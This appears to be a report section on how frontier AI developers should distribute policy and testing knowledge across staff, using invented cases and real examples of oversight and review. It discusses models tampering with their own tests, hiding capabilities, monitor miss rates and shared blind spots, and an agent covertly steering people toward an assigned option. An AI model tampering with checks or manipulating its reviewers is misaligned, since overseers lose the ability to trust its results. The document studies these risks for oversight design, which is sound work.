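A hypothetical developer has a threshold for models that let someone with no security training carry out an attack that normally takes a professional. An engineer misremembers it as a threshold for models that outperform professionals. She gives the model 40 expert-level challenges, it solves three, and she reports that it is well below the threshold. Her test was competent, but it measured the wrong capability. A model that fails most expert challenges might still help a beginner carry out a routine break-in. She needed to have beginners attempt an attack, some with the model's help and some without.

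At the same company, another engineer checks whether the model tampers with its own tests. She plants some tampered runs, and her monitor catches 60% of them. She then searches the real runs, finds nothing, and writes "no tampering detected". A policy officer preparing a summary for the chief executive changes this to "the model does not tamper with its tests". If the model had tampered with two runs, the monitor would have had a 16% chance of missing both (0.4 × 0.4).

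| Arrangement | The engineer tests the wrong capability | The policy officer reads "not detected" as "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| Every engineer knows some policy | Likely to prevent it, if she checks the wording or asks the threshold's owner | Misses it, unless the engineer sees the final summary |
| Specialists connect the teams | Catch it before testing, if they see the plan | Catch it, if they compare the summary with the engineer's report |
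| An independent group can block the decision | Catches it late, and only if it compares the test with the threshold | Catches it, if it reads the engineer's report as well as the summary |

Teaching policy to engineers does little to prevent the policy officer's mistake, because he doesn't understand how tests can fail. To cover both cases, policy staff also need to learn about testing. Two easy habits would also help under any arrangement. The engineer could copy the exact wording of the threshold into her test plan, and the policy officer could ask her to approve the sentence that summarises her result.

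### What each arrangement costs

How much time policy training takes from technical work depends on how much the company wants its engineers to know. At a company with 200 safety engineers, a 40-hour annual course for each of them would take 8,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of four or five full-time specialists. A two-hour briefing would take 400 hours, less than a quarter of one full-time job. The worry about technical depth is therefore a good reason not to try to make every engineer a policy expert, but it is a weak objection to teaching them all the basics.

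Shared knowledge can also leave nobody responsible. Murali Rani and colleagues found that practitioners were often unclear about which roles had the power to decide. If everyone on a team has learned to check thresholds, the engineer may assume the reviewer will check, while the reviewer assumes the engineer already has. Each threshold needs a named owner, even if the whole team knows it.

Specialists avoid that confusion only if people consult them in time. If the invented company's specialist sees the expert challenges after three weeks of testing, she has to ask for a different test just before launch, and a product manager has good reason to refuse. Murali Rani and colleagues recommend involving experts from several disciplines early in a project. A company that depends on one specialist also lacks her expertise when she goes on holiday, and the teams she works between may stop talking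 directly to each other.

An independent group can resist pressure to meet a launch date better than a colleague can, but it may not have enough access to judge the technical work. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that access matters. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and the company had shared only some of it with METR. METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. Among other problems, it criticised a staff survey's sample size and wording.

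Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also thought the public report "overall understates" how much development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. With better access, METR could dispute Anthropic's reading of a particular threshold as well as criticise its argument.

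METR had no power to stop any work, and it published its review on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it covered. Anthropic's redactions also limited what outsiders could do with the findings. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped from METR's assessment midway.

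An internal group could see the redacted evidence and act the same day, but its members would work for the company they were supposed to restrain. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has this access but can't block a release. A developer that wants both access and independence probably needs insiders who can pause a decision and outsiders who can check whether the insiders were right.

### What other engineering fields chose

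Software security faced this choice about two decades earlier. Microsoft made its Security Development Lifecycle, a procedure for building safer software, compulsory in 2004, and it came to combine all three arrangements. Technical staff took at least one security class a year, and each project had a security adviser. The adviser led a final review before release and could refuse approval. The product team then had to fix the problem or take the dispute to senior executives, who could overrule the adviser.

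The EU's GDPR requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer and to involve that person "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue concerning personal data. The organisation must give the officer the necessary resources and access. It can't tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss the officer for doing it. These rules address late consultation, poor access and fear of dismissal. The officer advises and monitors, but can't veto decisions.

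For nearly three decades, until a new version replaced them in February 2026, American medical device rules required every design review to include someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review, along with any specialists the review needed. A manufacturer could therefore choose an engineer from another team, who would understand the device but have less reason to defend the design.

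These examples show what each field settled on, but not whether it worked best. Microsoft's products might have become safer because of the classes, the advisers or the final reviews, and a company that adopts all three can't easily separate their effects. Reviewers in these fields also have an easier task than those in AI safety. A security adviser can look for known kinds of flaw, while an AI safety reviewer may have to judge whether a model is hiding a capability that nobody can reliably test for.

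Airport screening and clinical laboratories have ways to measure whether reviewers notice mistakes. Pistillo and colleagues describe how the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the testers know, or face sanctions.

An AI developer could do the same with the two invented mistakes by planting misread thresholds in some test plans and overconfident sentences in some summaries, then comparing how many trained engineers, specialists and an independent group each miss. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. This bias would matter less when comparing the groups, as long as they were all equally suspicious.

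### When AI agents do more of the work

AI agents now do much of the research and engineering at frontier developers, which changes what people need to know. Pistillo and colleagues divide the work into execution, review and decision-making. Of these, execution has shifted most to agents. As of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. People still set the broad direction and make consequential decisions such as releases.

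Much of the review of AI agents' work is now automated. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts of that work, or about 100,000 a week. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50 of them a week, or one in 2,000. The filtering means the 50 aren't a random sample, but people still don't see nearly all of what agents do.

One prediction is that human judgment about rules will become more important. An agent could write the invented company's 40 expert challenges in an afternoon, but they would test the wrong thing if the engineer had given it the wrong threshold. Choosing what to test would then be a larger part of her contribution. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic project in which agents designed all the experiments and people's only meaningful contribution was setting the direction. Peter McCrory of Anthropic argues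 similarly in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that the value of AI work in general depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it, and that this makes human oversight and direction more valuable.

McCrory's evidence may be out of date. He said in January that Claude struggled most with the most complex tasks people gave it, and models have improved a good deal since then. Agents can also read safety frameworks, and one might detect a mismatch between the engineer's test and the threshold before any colleague does. Remembering the wording would then be less useful than it is now. People would still have to settle what a disputed word means and how much risk to accept. They would also need to check the agent's work, because AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee, as Pistillo and colleagues point out. If the agent that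 designs the test and the agent that reviews it misread the threshold in the same way, the review won't catch the error.

The opposing prediction is that people who stop doing technical work will lose the ability to judge it. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. The company describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised. Some staff did tasks without AI to stay in practice.

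Other staff at Anthropic weren't worried. One thought lost skills could be regained if needed, and another doubted that coding would ever return to the old way. The survey can't show who is right, because respondents described their own skills and weren't tested. Responses also weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to reply. At the time of the survey, most respondents could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. By October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure comes partly from informal polls, but even a much smaller gain would leave each person with far more work to check.

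Experts can also defer to a machine even when their skills are intact. In a study described by The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the tool. The group was small, but the result is a reason not to assume that a specialist will catch what an agent misses. In a more recent trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour 86% of the time, though that figure alone doesn't show how often they would have chosen it without the agent. A reviewer could protect herself somewhat by writing down her own judgment before reading the agent's recommendation.

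Both predictions could come true, and developers would then depend more on a skill that fewer of their staff had. Testing human reviewers would give some warning of this. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flawed agent proposals and measuring how many the reviewers reject. Apollo has already tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in a similar way, so it has some stake in more testing, but the gap it identifies is real. Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

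Reviewers also need to know when they can act. In a September incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues don't explain the delay, so it may have been unrelated to policy. But if OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious security alerts covered this alert, someone needed to know the rule and feel free to use it.

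If agents eventually take over review entirely, the most important policy question for a developer will be which decisions to reserve for people. Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, it hasn't said which ones.

### Who needs to know what

The levels below are minimums for a large frontier developer. They are judgments based on what each job involves, since no experiment has compared them.

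| Job | Usage policy | Safety framework | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform software engineer | Awareness | Awareness | Awareness |
| Alignment researcher | Awareness | Awareness, or working knowledge if her results go into a system card | Awareness |
| Capability evaluator | Awareness | Working knowledge | Awareness |
| Threat modeller | Awareness | Specialist knowledge of the thresholds in her field | Awareness |
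| Safeguards engineer | Working knowledge | Awareness | Awareness |
| Engineer who investigates incidents | Awareness | Working knowledge | Working knowledge of reporting duties |
| Societal impact researcher | Working knowledge | Awareness | Working knowledge of privacy rules |
| Head of a technical safety team | Working knowledge | Specialist knowledge | Working knowledge |

Only the threat modeller and the head of the team need specialist knowledge of the company's own framework. A new employee can learn that framework on the job more easily than she can learn to design a good evaluation. None of the roles in the table requires specialist legal knowledge, because a large developer has lawyers, but the investigator needs to know more law than most of her colleagues because of the reporting deadlines.

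Some duties require more policy knowledge than these levels. A platform engineer who builds the system that stores test records may need to know what an auditor will ask for. A safeguards engineer needs working knowledge of the framework once she supplies the failure rates that a release depends on. At a small company, one person may do several of these jobs and have no policy colleague to consult, so she needs to know more and have an outside lawyer to call.

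Policy staff need a matching list of the technical knowledge each role requires. An awareness of how evaluations work is enough for someone who only drafts answers to government consultations, but someone who summarises test results for the chief executive needs working knowledge, including what a monitor's miss rate means and when to ask the engineer before changing a sentence.
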